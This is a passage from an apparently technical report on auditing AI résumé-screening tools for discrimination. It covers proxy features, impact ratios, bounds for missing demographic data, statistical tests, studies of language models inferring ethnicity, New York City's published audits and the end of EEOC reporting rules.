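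Criminal records can stand in for race because Black Americans are imprisoned at several times the rate of white Americans. The EEOC relied on such national data in its 2012 guidance. Zip codes predict race where neighborhoods remain segregated, which is presumably why Illinois named them in its AI amendment. A few schools' names strongly predict race or sex. Most students at Morehouse, Derek Mobley's college, are Black men, and Smith College's undergraduates are women. Other school names may predict family income better than race, and federal employment law does not protect social class.

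| Feature | Protected group it may track | Evidence | How far the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree requirement | Race, ethnicity; also age | 46% of white and 36% of Black workers hold a bachelor's degree (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | Strong nationally; varies greatly by job |
| Employment gap | Sex, pregnancy, disability | Causes listed by Fuller and colleagues; women's lower participation in the labor force | Plausible mechanism; no rates by group among applicants |
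| Graduation year, length of experience | Age | Most graduates finish in their early twenties | Strong, except for late graduates and career changers |
| Foreign school or language | National origin, ethnicity | Models inferred ethnicity from languages (Tan and colleagues) | Strong for languages in synthetic résumés; weaker for schools |
| Criminal record | Race | National imprisonment rates | Strong nationally; unknown for most applicant pools |
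| Postcode | Race | Residential segregation | Depends on the city |
| School name | Race, sex; also class, which federal law does not protect | Historically Black colleges and women's colleges | Strong for a few schools, weak for most |

A row in this table is a reason to examine a feature at a particular employer, but it cannot show that the feature disadvantages anyone there.

### A degree rule applied to national figures

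The degree requirement is the easiest proxy to work through because it has the best public data. Suppose a knockout rule rejects everyone without a bachelor's degree, and the applicants exactly mirror the US labor force aged 25 and over. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, that labor force included 19.2 million Black workers in October 2026, of whom 7.0 million had a bachelor's degree or more, so the rule would pass 36.2% of them. Asian workers have the highest rate, 71.3%, so the impact ratio for Black workers is 0.362/0.713, or 0.51. The table repeats the calculation for the other groups and for people who were unemployed that month, who might resemble job applicants more closely.

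| Group | Share of labor force with a degree | Impact ratio | Share of unemployed with a degree | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 71.3% | 1.00 | 74.5% | 1.00 |
| White | 46.1% | 0.65 | 38.5% | 0.52 |
| Black | 36.2% | 0.51 | 24.6% | 0.33 |
| Hispanic | 28.9% | 0.41 | 20.1% | 0.27 |

Every group except Asian workers falls below four-fifths, including white workers. These ratios depend heavily on the comparison group. If no Asian workers apply, the white rate becomes the benchmark, and the ratio for Black workers in the labor force rises from 0.51 to 0.79, just under the threshold. The figures for the unemployed are less reliable because the survey includes few unemployed Asian workers.

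Other official figures give different ratios. *The Good News Is That There Are Nearly 9 Million Black Americans* (The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, 2026) reports Census Bureau data for 2025, in which 29.9% of Black adults and 43.2% of non-Hispanic white adults over 25 hold a bachelor's degree, a ratio of 0.69. The Pew Research Center, using a different Census survey for 2024, found 27% and 41%, a ratio of 0.66. Among the unemployed, the ratio is 0.64. Part of the difference comes from definitions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts white Hispanics as white, which lowers the white rate and brings the ratio closer to 1. The Census figures include retired people, who are less likely to have degrees.

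These figures all describe people who mostly never applied for the job. Nearly all applicants for an actuary job have degrees, whatever their race, so a degree requirement might have an impact ratio close to 1. For a job supervising a warehouse shift, perhaps 25% of white applicants and 12% of Black applicants have degrees, which would make the ratio 0.48.

Courts have rejected bias claims based on statistics that do not represent the people qualified for the job. In *Mandala v. NTT Data* (2020), two Black men whom a technology company had turned away because of their convictions cited national figures on racial disparities in arrest and imprisonment. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of their case because the jobs required technical skills and education, and the national figures did not show the same disparity among people with those qualifications. The Supreme Court had accepted statewide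 census figures in *Griggs*, but for work that required far less specialized training.

The rule can also change the pool. If the advertisement mentions the degree requirement, many people without degrees will not apply. Let *p* be the share of a group's potential applicants who have degrees, and *d* the share of those without degrees whom the advertisement puts off. The share of the group's actual applicants with degrees is then

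*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

With the labor-force rates for white and Black workers and *d* = 0.9, 89.5% of white applicants and 85.0% of Black applicants pass the rule. The impact ratio is 0.95, so the rule looks nearly harmless in the employer's records. Without deterrence, the ratio would be 0.79. An employer that states its requirement clearly will therefore tend to have a better ratio than one that hides it in the application form, even if both hire the same people.

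National or local figures can help show whether a job advertisement is discouraging qualified people from applying. If 90% of an employer's applicants have degrees, but only half the people doing the same job nearby do, the advertisement is probably having that effect. The ratio among applicants will not reveal this because it leaves out people who never applied.

Having a degree also correlates with age and sex. The Census Bureau (2025) found that 42.8% of people aged 25 to 39 had a bachelor's degree in 2024, compared with 34.2% of people aged 55 and over, a ratio of 0.80. In the October 2026 labor force, 50.7% of women and 42.3% of men had one, so a degree rule favors women. A gap filter probably favors men. An employer that used both could report nearly equal overall selection rates for men and women, even though one rule disproportionately rejected men and the other disproportionately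 rejected women. Since *Connecticut v. Teal*, a balanced overall result has not been a defense for either rule.

### Testing whether a feature is a proxy

An auditor can test each feature on the employer's own applicants. For each applicant, the auditor needs a record of the features from the inventory, the tool's decision and, stored separately, the applicant's protected characteristics.

The auditor starts by training a simple model to predict the protected group from the other features. The model learns from part of the records and makes predictions for the rest, so it can't succeed by memorizing individuals. A common measure of its success is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen group member a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant from outside the group. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

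The auditor then removes one feature, retrains the model and measures how far the AUC falls. Separately, the auditor neutralizes the same feature in the screening tool, reruns the applications and recomputes the selection rates. Neutralizing a knockout rule means switching it off and scoring the people it had rejected. In a scoring model, it usually means giving everyone the same typical value, because a tool may penalize a blank.

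Suppose a screening tool passes 30% of applicants under 40 and 21% of those aged 40 or over, for an impact ratio of 0.70. The auditor's model predicts who is 40 or over from everything but age, with an AUC of 0.95. Removing graduation year lowers the AUC only to 0.94 and raises the impact ratio only to 0.71, because the start date of an applicant's first job carries almost the same information. Removing both lowers the AUC to 0.72 and raises the impact ratio to 0.88. Related features therefore need testing together as well as separately. Predicting the group from each feature alone also helps, because it shows how much that feature could reveal if the others were missing.

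A feature may predict the protected group well but have no effect on selection because the tool ignores it, though that could change in the next version. Another feature may affect selection a great deal without predicting any group, as a degree question does when men and women hold degrees at the same rate. Computing selection rates by both credential and protected group in every run distinguishes these cases with little extra work.

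Retraining a scoring model without the feature is a more realistic test of a permanent change. But if the model learned from recruiters who preferred younger people, the retrained version may give more weight to other features that indicate youth. The impact ratio may then barely change, or get worse.

A proxy can also measure something the job needs, so identifying one doesn't settle whether the employer should drop it. *PopResume* (2026), a dataset for testing résumé screeners, separates two effects of a protected characteristic. One, labeled business necessity, runs through qualifications the job requires. The other runs through features such as those used in "redlining", the old practice of refusing loans by neighborhood. Someone has to decide which category each feature belongs in before calculating anything, and a degree could go in either, depending on the job.

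### What survives anonymization

Many employers remove the most obvious proxies (names, photographs and contact details) before scoring, as Eightfold's parser does. Tan and colleagues tested how much the remaining text reveals.

The researchers took 100 job advertisements from Singapore, covering 20 occupations and excluding any that asked for a particular language. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote one résumé for each. The researchers then made 40 copies of each résumé, five for each of eight groups: men or women who were Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian. To each copy they added a section on languages, club activities, volunteering and hobbies, with entries that Singaporeans would associate with that group. One copy listed Mandarin and Hokkien, another mosque volunteering, another baking pastries. Including the original, there were 41 résumés per job, all with the same qualifications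 and work history, and 4,100 in total.

Language models then guessed the candidate's ethnicity and gender. The researchers scored the guesses with F1, which combines the share of a model's guesses that are right with the share of each group it correctly identifies, and has a maximum of 1. Across the models, F1 ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. People could do this too, with an F1 of 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender in a small study of 32 volunteers.

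To find out which clues revealed ethnicity and gender, the researchers removed them from the résumés in stages and tested one model, Gemini 3 Flash. The model identified ethnicity about as well from languages alone as from all the clues, but its F1 score fell to 0.130 when every clue was removed. It needed several clues to identify gender. F1 was 0.474 with languages alone, about what guessing would give, 0.774 with activities added, 0.861 with volunteering as well, and 0.980 with hobbies too.

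The clues also affected results. In one test, 18 models scored each résumé from 1 to 100 for its job. The 41 résumés for each job differed only in the extra section, so they should all have tied for the top score. But a typical group had a résumé at the top for only about 30% of jobs, and the gap between the best- and worst-placed groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points. Résumés suggesting Chinese men ranked highest on average, and those suggesting Malay women ranked lowest. Asking the models to explain their scores did not reliably help. Some entries might be relevant to a job, such as a robotics club for an engineer, but when only the stated language differed, the Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models tested this way.

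These résumés were deliberately stereotypical, so the experiment measures how sensitive the models are to strong clues. Real résumés will usually contain fainter ones. The researchers also always removed languages last, so they could not tell whether hobbies and volunteering would have revealed ethnicity without the language line. The same problem arose with graduation year and first job.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, closed that gap by listing the same language skill, professional English, on every résumé. They wrote 20 strong résumés for four professional occupations in Sydney, then added community involvement, activities and interests suggesting an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. The clues came at three levels, from explicit to community ties to subtle. With controls, the set had 620 résumés. Nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone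 can download, had to name the background or say they could not determine it.

The nine models named the intended group 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with subtle clues the rate ranged from 8.6% for the weakest model to 69.0% for the strongest. An auditor who tested only explicit clues would have missed this difference, and the results of testing subtle clues on a single model would have depended heavily on which model the auditor chose. Because models can infer the group from other clues, deleting the language field is not enough to anonymize a résumé.

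Chen and Xiao, however, found almost no effect on hiring decisions. Any shared effect on minority candidates' suitability scores was below 0.13 points out of 100, compared with Anglo candidates. The large disparity that appeared in a forced-choice test came from the test's format. Most models recommended every candidate for the shortlist, partly because the résumés were so strong, and no disparity can appear when everyone passes. The models were fairly small, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, and employers may buy larger ones.

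Both experiments found that models can recover ethnicity from anonymized résumés, but their results differ on how much this matters afterwards. The results are consistent if models use the information mainly when candidates are close and the shortlist is short, but neither experiment tested this. Both varied only the personal details and held qualifications constant, so they don't measure how a model treats a missing degree or a career gap. Deleting all the free text would remove the clues to ethnicity, but it would also remove volunteering and community work, which may be the best recent evidence of ability for an applicant without conventional credentials, such as someone who has spent two years caring for a parent.

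### Tracing information through one tool

A clue can affect a score only if it reaches the part of the software that calculates the score. In a Swedish study, Brännström and colleagues examined proxies by drawing the recruitment process as a network of information stores (a CV, an extracted profile, a ranked list) connected by the steps that turn one into another. For each harm they were worried about, they looked for an unbroken path from a source of bias to the candidate's result. The path is broken if an early step discards the information that the harm depends on.

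The researchers concluded that the matching tool could not penalize an irregular career because it reads no dates. Since it cannot detect employment gaps, it also could not penalize parental leave, which ruled out one source of sex discrimination. Location was the only remaining concern, because the distance factor in the tool's score favored people in cities and industrial regions and could disadvantage groups concentrated elsewhere. The researchers recommended removing the factor, adapting it to each vacancy or simulating its effects.

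One of the most suspect features in the table cannot cause harm in this tool, and an auditor who assumed it could would have wasted time on it. But the researchers did not test the software, and they acknowledge that a map of this kind can show only where bias is possible.

Their conclusion about sex also depends on the tool's replacement of gendered words in CVs and job descriptions with neutral ones. The researchers assumed that, if this worked, sex could not affect the results through language. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it does. That study anonymized German résumés written by language models and neutralized their gendered wording. It then fitted a regression that keeps only the words most useful for predicting gender, repeating the process 30 times for each language model. Gender remained strongly predictable, and the useful words were neutral,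 including *Fachkraft* (skilled worker), *Sport* and, for one family of models, *ergebnisorientiert* (goal-oriented). Ethnicity was only weakly predictable, unlike in the Singapore and Sydney experiments, where the researchers had planted clues to it.

The German résumés may reflect how language models write about men and women more than how men and women write about themselves, although this matters less as more applicants use software to write their résumés. The Swedish tool compares the meaning of the extracted text with the job description, so any gendered wording that survives extraction could still affect the score. The prediction test belongs on the extracted profile, because the matching score depends on that profile and not on the original CV. If a model cannot predict sex from the extracted profiles, the path that the diagram shows as closed is also closed in practice.

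## Collecting the data and bounding what is missing

To test whether extracted profiles contain clues to an applicant's sex, an auditor has to know which applicants are women, and few employers know this about everyone who applies. Most other calculations in a bias audit also depend on records that an employer has to start keeping before applications arrive. Two years after a hiring round, an auditor with the old files can still recompute a selection rate, but will probably never learn the race of an applicant who skipped the question.

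### One row for each application

The auditor needs one row of data for every application to every job.

| Field | What it makes possible | Usual state |
|---|---|---|
| Race, ethnicity, sex | Selection rates by protected group | Optional question on the form, with many blanks |
| Age, disability | Rates for groups that other statutes protect | Rarely collected from applicants |
| Degree, other training, gaps, earlier occupations | Selection rates by credential | Somewhere in the résumé, rarely a field of its own |
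| Last stage reached, and why the application stopped there | Tracing a disparity to one step | Often a single rejection reason; nothing for abandoned forms |
| Score | Testing any cutoff | Held by the vendor, sometimes only as a tier |
| Threshold in force that day | Selection as it actually happened | Seldom in published audits |
| Job | Comparing people who competed with each other | Often absent from published audits |
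| Tool version | Comparing one year with the next | Often absent from published audits |

For the army sergeant applying to be a data analyst, the credential fields would show no bachelor's degree, one bootcamp certificate, 24 months since her last job, and no previous job as an analyst. All of this is in her application, but if it has already been turned into fields, the vendor's parser probably did it, and the parser is one of the things under test. A parser that does not recognize her certificate will list her as having no training since the army. The audit file will then group her with people who have no credential, which will hide any penalty on bootcamp graduates. A safer method is for two people to code a few hundred randomly chosen applications by hand and compare the results with the parser's fields.

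The auditor also has to settle the definitions before looking at any outcomes. An employment gap could mean six months without a job at any time, or only the months since the last job, and a year of full-time study might or might not count. With enough definitions to choose from, someone who has seen the results can usually find one that produces a disparity or one that hides it.

Employers normally learn an applicant's age after hiring, when they collect a date of birth for payroll. Federal law does not forbid asking applicants their age, but under EEOC regulations the agency looks closely at such questions, so most application forms leave them out. The date of a first job or degree is only a rough substitute for age, especially for late graduates and career changers.

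People who start the form and give up leave no record unless the software saves drafts. Suppose 300 people with employment gaps and 400 without start a form that demands an explanation for any gap over six months. Half of those with gaps quit at that question, and 40 of those without quit for other reasons. The tool passes 45 of the 150 remaining people with gaps and 126 of the 360 without. In the employer's records, the pass rates are 30% and 35%, an impact ratio of 0.86. Counted from everyone who started, the rates are 15% and 31.5%, and the ratio is 0.48. The employer's web statistics won't identify who left, but they can show on which page. Hiding the question from a random half of visitors would show how many applicants quit because of it.

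### What 116 published audits contained

New York City's Local Law 144 has produced the largest public collection of bias audits. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The search found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one position as one audit. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies were represented, although an industry report found that more than 98% use applicant tracking software.

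The search took hundreds of hours because the researchers knew of no central register. Some employers and auditors overwrote the old audit by posting the new year's at the same web address. One report disappeared before the team had saved a copy, so they left it out. They could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with a 2024 successor, although the law requires an audit every year.

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. In several, the applicants without this information far outnumbered those with it. The researchers could not identify the job in 62% of the audits, the date the employer first used the tool in 86%, or the auditor in 3.4%. Without a version number, they could not tell whether a changed ratio in 2024 came from new software or new applicants. Nearly every audit reported results only for the sex and race categories that the law lists, so the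 collection contains almost nothing about age or disability, let alone degrees or employment gaps.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data (records of real candidates). Another 16% used test data, which the law allows when there is too little historical data, and the remaining 9% did not make the source clear. Some of the test data could not have revealed bias in any tool. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a Python function that returns random numbers. Random scores differ between groups only by chance, so the impact ratios approach 1 as the sample grows, whatever the real software does. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

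Historical data had a different weakness. The law lets an auditor pool records from many employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. The researchers found that the airline JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington had posted audits with identical results for products from HireVue, which sells hiring assessments. Pooling is a plausible explanation, but the researchers could not confirm it. If one pooled employer sets a far higher cutoff than the others, its rejected applicants are a small part of the total and the published ratio hardly changes.

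In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, and all of the low ratios were for race or for race and sex combined. Because each audit contains many ratios, this does not mean that half the tools discriminate. Gerchick and colleagues cite the smaller collection by Wright and colleagues, in which 96% of 386 ratios exceeded 0.8. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, an audit with 20 of them would have at least one low ratio 56% of the time. The ratios in an audit are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but a reader needs to know which ratio is low and how many people it is based on. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate below four-fifths of the white rate. The others showed no clear pattern.

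The audits' calculations also varied. The law defines the impact ratio so that it cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison. Some printed selection rates did not match the counts in the same table. For two tools, selection had the opposite of its usual meaning. One, from the coding-test company HackerRank, detects plagiarism, so a high selection rate is bad for the group.

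Audit verdicts reflect few of these problems. The auditing firm BABL AI stated whether tools had "passed" various standards, including in its 2023 and 2024 audits of Eightfold's matching model, which lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which the firm gave a failing verdict. Another vendor's dashboard rated the results of an audit based only on test data as green, yellow or red, and all of them were green.

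Several HireVue audits reported results at two cutoffs, one separating the top tier of candidates from everyone else and one separating the bottom tier. This is more informative than the single cutoff at the median that the law requires.

### How far the missing people could move a ratio

An auditor who knows how many applicants have no recorded group can calculate how much they could change the result. Let *n* be the number of applicants known to belong to a group, *s* the number of those whom the tool selected, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. The group's true selection rate must satisfy

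*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

The lower bound on the group's selection rate is the rate if all *x* people belong to the group and the tool rejected every one. The upper bound is the rate if the tool selected them all instead. Gerchick and colleagues divided both bounds by the selection rate of the most selected group to get bounds on the impact ratio.

Suppose the tool selected 90 of 200 known Black applicants, 100 more applicants gave no race, and the comparison group's selection rate is 50%. The reported rate for Black applicants is 45%, for a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. If all 100 applicants who gave no race were Black and rejected, the rate would be at its lower bound of 90/300, or 30%, for a ratio of 0.60. If all 100 were Black and selected, the rate would be at its upper bound of 190/300, or 63.3%, for a ratio of 1.27. The data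 are therefore consistent with a serious disparity against Black applicants, or with one in their favor.

A few missing applicants can put a passing result in doubt. With *n* known and *x* unknown applicants, a reported ratio of *r* has a lower bound of *r*/(1 + *x*/*n*), which falls below 0.8 when *x* is greater than *n*(*r*/0.8 − 1). If there are 200 known applicants, this takes 26 unknown applicants when the reported ratio is 0.90, and six when it is 0.82.

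When Gerchick and colleagues applied the formula to the New York audits, 70% of the ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. This calculation is deliberately extreme because it puts every missing person into one group, which cannot be true for every group at once. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same racial and sex makeup as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. They doubted that this milder assumption would hold in practice, since people who decline to state their race may differ from those who state it. Both figures measure how often the audits cannot rule out a ratio below 0.8, and neither estimates how many tools break the four-fifths rule.

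An employer can do better than either calculation because it knows whether the tool selected each person who left the question blank. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report selection rates for this group too. Suppose the tool selected 45 of the 100 in the example and rejected 55. In the worst case for Black applicants, all 55 rejected people are Black and none of the 45 selected people are, so the rate is 90/255, or 35.3%. In the best case, the reverse is true and the rate is 135/245, or 55.1%. With the comparison group still at 50%, the range for the ratio narrows from 0.60–1.27 to 0.71–1.10.

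Holding the comparison group's rate fixed simplifies the calculation but does not quite give the worst case, because the 45 selected people could belong to that group. If the group had 200 known applicants and all 45 belonged to it, its rate would rise from 50% to 145/245, or 59.2%, and the ratio would again be 0.60. An auditor with the full records should let both rates vary.

The same formula works for credentials. Suppose a tool passed 60 of 400 applicants without degrees and 135 of 450 with them, and the parser found no education section for another 150. The reported ratio is 0.50, and the bounds are 0.36 and 1.27. The auditor can remove most of this uncertainty by reading the 150 résumés, which would take a day or two, but can't identify race from résumés with the same confidence.

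### Filling in the blanks

The simplest remedy is to ask applicants for demographic data on the application form. Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein (2026), employment lawyers at Littler, advise employers in *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* to keep the question voluntary and to use the answers only for reporting and self-audits, never for employment decisions. Some applicants will always skip a voluntary question, and those who expect discrimination have the most reason to, so every audit based on one needs bounds for the missing answers. The employer can get more answers by explaining who will see them and by storing them where recruiters cannot see them. If a "No" on the degree question ends the application before the demographic questions appear, the employer will have no demographic data on the people whom the knockout rule rejected.

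Where the answers are missing, an auditor can estimate race from names and addresses. The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which RAND Corporation researchers developed for health data and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later adopted to check lenders. The Census Bureau publishes the racial makeup of people with each common surname. The auditor multiplies each group's share of the surname by the proportion of that group's national population living in the applicant's neighborhood, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose half the people with a surname are white and half are Black, and the applicant's neighborhood is home to 1 in 100,000 white Americans and 4 in 100,000 Black Americans. The products are in the ratio 1 to 4, so the applicant has an 80% chance of being Black.

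Errors in this method tend to make a disparity look smaller. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply, and the tool selects 48% of the white applicants and 36% of the Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.75. The method mislabels 10% of the white applicants as Black and 20% of the Black applicants as white. If the errors are unrelated to selection, the selection rate is 336/900, or 37.3%, for people labeled Black and 504/1,100, or 45.8%, for people labeled white. The ratio rises to 0.81, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it.

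Auditors can count the applicant above as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one instead of assigning them to a single group. This still understates the gap if the tool favors white applicants over Black applicants who have the same surname and neighborhood. The errors may also be related to selection, because a Black applicant in a mostly white suburb is more likely to get the wrong label and may be more likely to have a degree.

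The method works less well for some non-traditional applicants. American surname tables may not include the name of a nurse who has just arrived from Lagos. A soldier's address reflects where the army posted her. Many women change their surname when they marry. First names can help the auditor infer sex, though less so for names from languages that the reference lists cover poorly. Neither names nor addresses reveal a disability. The auditor also needs the original applications, since parsers such as Eightfold's remove names and locations before scoring.

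A survey after the hiring decision can cover everything at once, including age, disability and the reason for a career gap. It can also reach people whom a knockout rule rejected. Its main weakness is that people who advanced are more likely to answer. Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, a selection-rate ratio of 0.70. If 60% of the selected people reply but only 20% of the rejected ones do, the replies come from 30 selected and 10 rejected men, and from 21 selected and 13 rejected women. The selection rates among those who replied are 75% for men and 61.8% for women, which raises the ratio to 0.82.

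This error is easier to correct than the others because the employer knows how many people it selected and rejected. If the auditor weights each reply from a selected person by 1/0.6 and each reply from a rejected person by 1/0.2, they recover the original 35 selected and 65 rejected women, and the ratio of 0.70. The correction fails if men and women with the same outcome reply at different rates. For example, rejected women who suspect bias might be especially keen to reply, or might want no further contact with the employer.

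None of these methods is accurate enough to use alone. The most defensible approach is probably to ask on the form, estimate the missing answers by a stated method, and publish the ratio from recorded answers, the ratio with estimates included, and the bounds. If all of these are above 0.8, the missing data hardly matter. If only some are, the reader can see how much the conclusion depends on guesses about people who did not answer.

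### Groups too small to report

Even when the data are complete, the published results can leave groups out. Local Law 144's exemption for categories below 2% of the data often removed Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander and American Indian applicants from the published results. Missing data also create the most uncertainty about these small groups. If 12 Pacific Islanders applied, the tool selected five, and 300 other applicants gave no race, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 97.8%.

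A minimum group size is useful because one decision can sharply change a small group's selection rate, and publishing results for three people may reveal who they are. But a fixed percentage is a poor test of whether a result is reliable. In a pool of 10,000 applicants, a group of 190 falls below the 2% threshold. If the tool selects 20% of them and 40% of everyone else, the difference is more than five standard errors, far more than chance would be likely to produce. In a pool of 500, a group of 10 meets the threshold, but if the tool selects four of them, a 95% confidence interval for the group's selection rate runs from about 12% to 74%.

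A better rule would report every group large enough to protect individuals' privacy, with a confidence interval beside each ratio. This matters more once the audit includes credentials, because each new field makes the groups smaller. A job with 400 applicants might have nine bootcamp graduates, four of them women. To get larger groups, the auditor can combine several hiring rounds for the same job if the tool version, rules and threshold stayed the same, which is another reason to record them.

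### The end of federal reporting

American employers have collected race and sex data for decades, partly because the federal government required it, but the EEOC voted in 2026 to end much of that requirement. On 21 July it proposed ending the EEO-1 report, in which private employers with 100 or more workers had stated the race and sex of their workforce every year since 1966. The commission approved the final rule by two votes to one on 8 December (Claims Journal, *Agency Ends Requirement for Employers to Report Data on Worker Race, Sex*, 2026). The rule also ends similar reports from unions, state and local governments and public schools, and will take effect after publication in the Federal Register. Employers may never file their 2025 figures, since the filing website had not opened by July, when Paretti and colleagues wrote about the proposal.

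The EEOC argued in its proposal that requiring every large employer to classify its workers by race, without any allegation of discrimination, may violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It warned that employers might discriminate to improve their numbers, as the Justice Department did in its opinion on disparate impact. The commission put its own contractor costs for collecting the data at more than $18 million over five years, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the rule, said that erasing the data would make discrimination harder to prove. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) adds that the reports were seldom enough to prove a case, though investigators often looked at them first. Karla Gilbride, the commission's general counsel under President Biden, told NPR that the reports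 quickly showed which employers to focus on.

The direct loss to screening audits is small, because the EEO-1 report counted employees and so never showed whom a tool had rejected. Two of the lesser-known reports in the proposal covered applicants, at least on paper. One called for the race and sex of applicants to certain apprenticeship programs run jointly by unions and employers, which would have been useful for studying people who train outside universities.

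The indirect loss of data may be larger, because employers now have one less reason to ask applicants for demographic information. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the commission, argues that it can still subpoena demographic data during an investigation, but a subpoena can reach only data that an employer has collected. According to Reed Smith, the July proposal kept the general rule that private employers retain personnel records for one year, or until a charge or lawsuit is over. One year is too short to combine hiring rounds or compare tool versions, so an auditor should ask the employer to keep the files longer.

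Many employers will keep collecting the data anyway. The US Chamber of Commerce told the EEOC that many companies plan to do so to help them comply with discrimination law, and California, Illinois and Massachusetts have their own reporting laws. From July 2027, Colorado will require employers with at least 100 workers to file their EEO-1 figures with the state, using the form as it stood on 1 March 2026. New York City's Local Law 144 instead requires results by whichever categories employers must report to the EEOC on the EEO-1 form, so the city may have to define the categories itself once the federal requirement ends.

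Federal contractors have lost more, because their rules covered applicants. The regulations under Executive Order 11246, which banned discrimination by contractors, required them to record applicants' race and sex where possible. The Labor Department rescinded those regulations effective 26 October 2026, according to HR Daily Advisor, a website for personnel managers.

Disability data have fared worst. The main routine source of such data on American job applicants was probably Form CC-305, on which federal contractors had to invite applicants and employees to state whether they had a disability. The White House budget office renewed the form through 2029 in the summer of 2026. Five weeks later, on 21 August, the Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP) published a final rule abolishing it, according to the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026), and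 the form went out of use on 21 September. Contractors no longer have to collect disability data on applicants, referrals or hires for affirmative action, according to the National Organization on Disability's *What Employers Need to Know* (2026).

It is also unclear whether employers may still voluntarily ask applicants about disability. DirectEmployers reports that contractors can, if they comply with the Americans with Disabilities Act. But *OFCCP Ends Disability Utilization Goals and Inquiries into Disability* (Goldstein, 2026) explains that OFCCP abolished the form based on its view that the act bars such questions without exception. If that view is right, an employer violates the act even if it asks only to check its software for bias. Until a court settles the point, cautious employers will probably not ask. An auditor who wants to know how a tool treats someone with a two-year gap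 for cancer treatment will then have to submit test résumés or find an outside researcher to survey applicants.

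## Measuring selection by job, stage and credential

An employer with a row of data for every application can use simple arithmetic to calculate how often its tool selects each group. The result depends on which applicants the auditor counts, where the cutoff lies and whether the auditor combines several jobs into one figure, and any of these choices can make a failing tool appear to pass.

### Selection rates and significance at each stage

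Suppose 400 white and 200 Black people apply for the data analyst job. A degree question rejects some of them, a model scores the rest, and a recruiter interviews some of those it recommends. The selection rate at each stage is the number who pass divided by the number who reached that stage.

| Stage | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
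| Degree question | 300 of 400 (75%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.80 | −3.8 |
| Model | 120 of 300 (40%) | 42 of 120 (35%) | 0.88 | −1.0 |
| Recruiter | 60 of 120 (50%) | 20 of 42 (48%) | 0.95 | −0.3 |
| Whole process | 60 of 400 (15%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 0.67 | −1.7 |

Every stage meets the four-fifths rule, but the whole process does not, because the stages' selection-rate ratios multiply (0.80 × 0.875 × 0.952 = 0.67).

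The last column comes from the two-proportion z-test, which compares the gap between two selection rates with the gap that chance typically produces. For groups with selection rates s₁ and s₂ and n₁ and n₂ applicants,

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p is the share of both groups together who pass. At the degree question, p is 420/600, or 0.70, the gap is −0.15 and the denominator is 0.040, so z is −3.8. If the two groups had the same underlying chance of passing, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time.

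The ratio and the z-test give different results here. The degree question just meets the four-fifths rule, but chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Although the whole process falls well short of four-fifths, its z-value is within the range expected from chance because only 80 people got interviews. An auditor who tested only the final result might attribute the disparity to chance and never examine the degree question, which caused more than half of it.

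A z-value near zero may mean only that few people passed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between selection rates of 50% and 40%, an auditor needs about 385 applicants in each group. If the rates are 10% and 8%, the ratio is still 0.8, but the auditor needs about 3,200 in each, so disparities are hardest to confirm when selection rates are low. If only a handful of people in a group pass, the formula is unreliable, and the auditor should use Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly.

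### Correcting for many tests

An audit of 20 jobs at three stages for eight groups involves 480 tests. Even if the tool treated every group alike, about 24 of the tests would give a z-value outside the range −1.96 to 1.96.

The usual remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The auditor converts each z-value to a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m tests, the limit for the smallest p-value is 0.05 × 1/m, the limit for the next is 0.05 × 2/m, and so on. The auditor finds the last p-value that is within its limit and flags that test and all those before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the flagged results should then be false alarms.

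If five jobs have p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, four are below 0.05. The correction compares these p-values, in order, with limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so it flags the first three jobs but not the fourth.

The correction also drops some real disparities, and a court looking at a single job has only one test to consider. An audit should therefore report the number of flagged results with and without the correction. The auditor also needs to decide in advance which tests to group together, since adding a hundred tests of jobs with no disparity makes the significance threshold stricter for every test.

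### The median and the real cutoff

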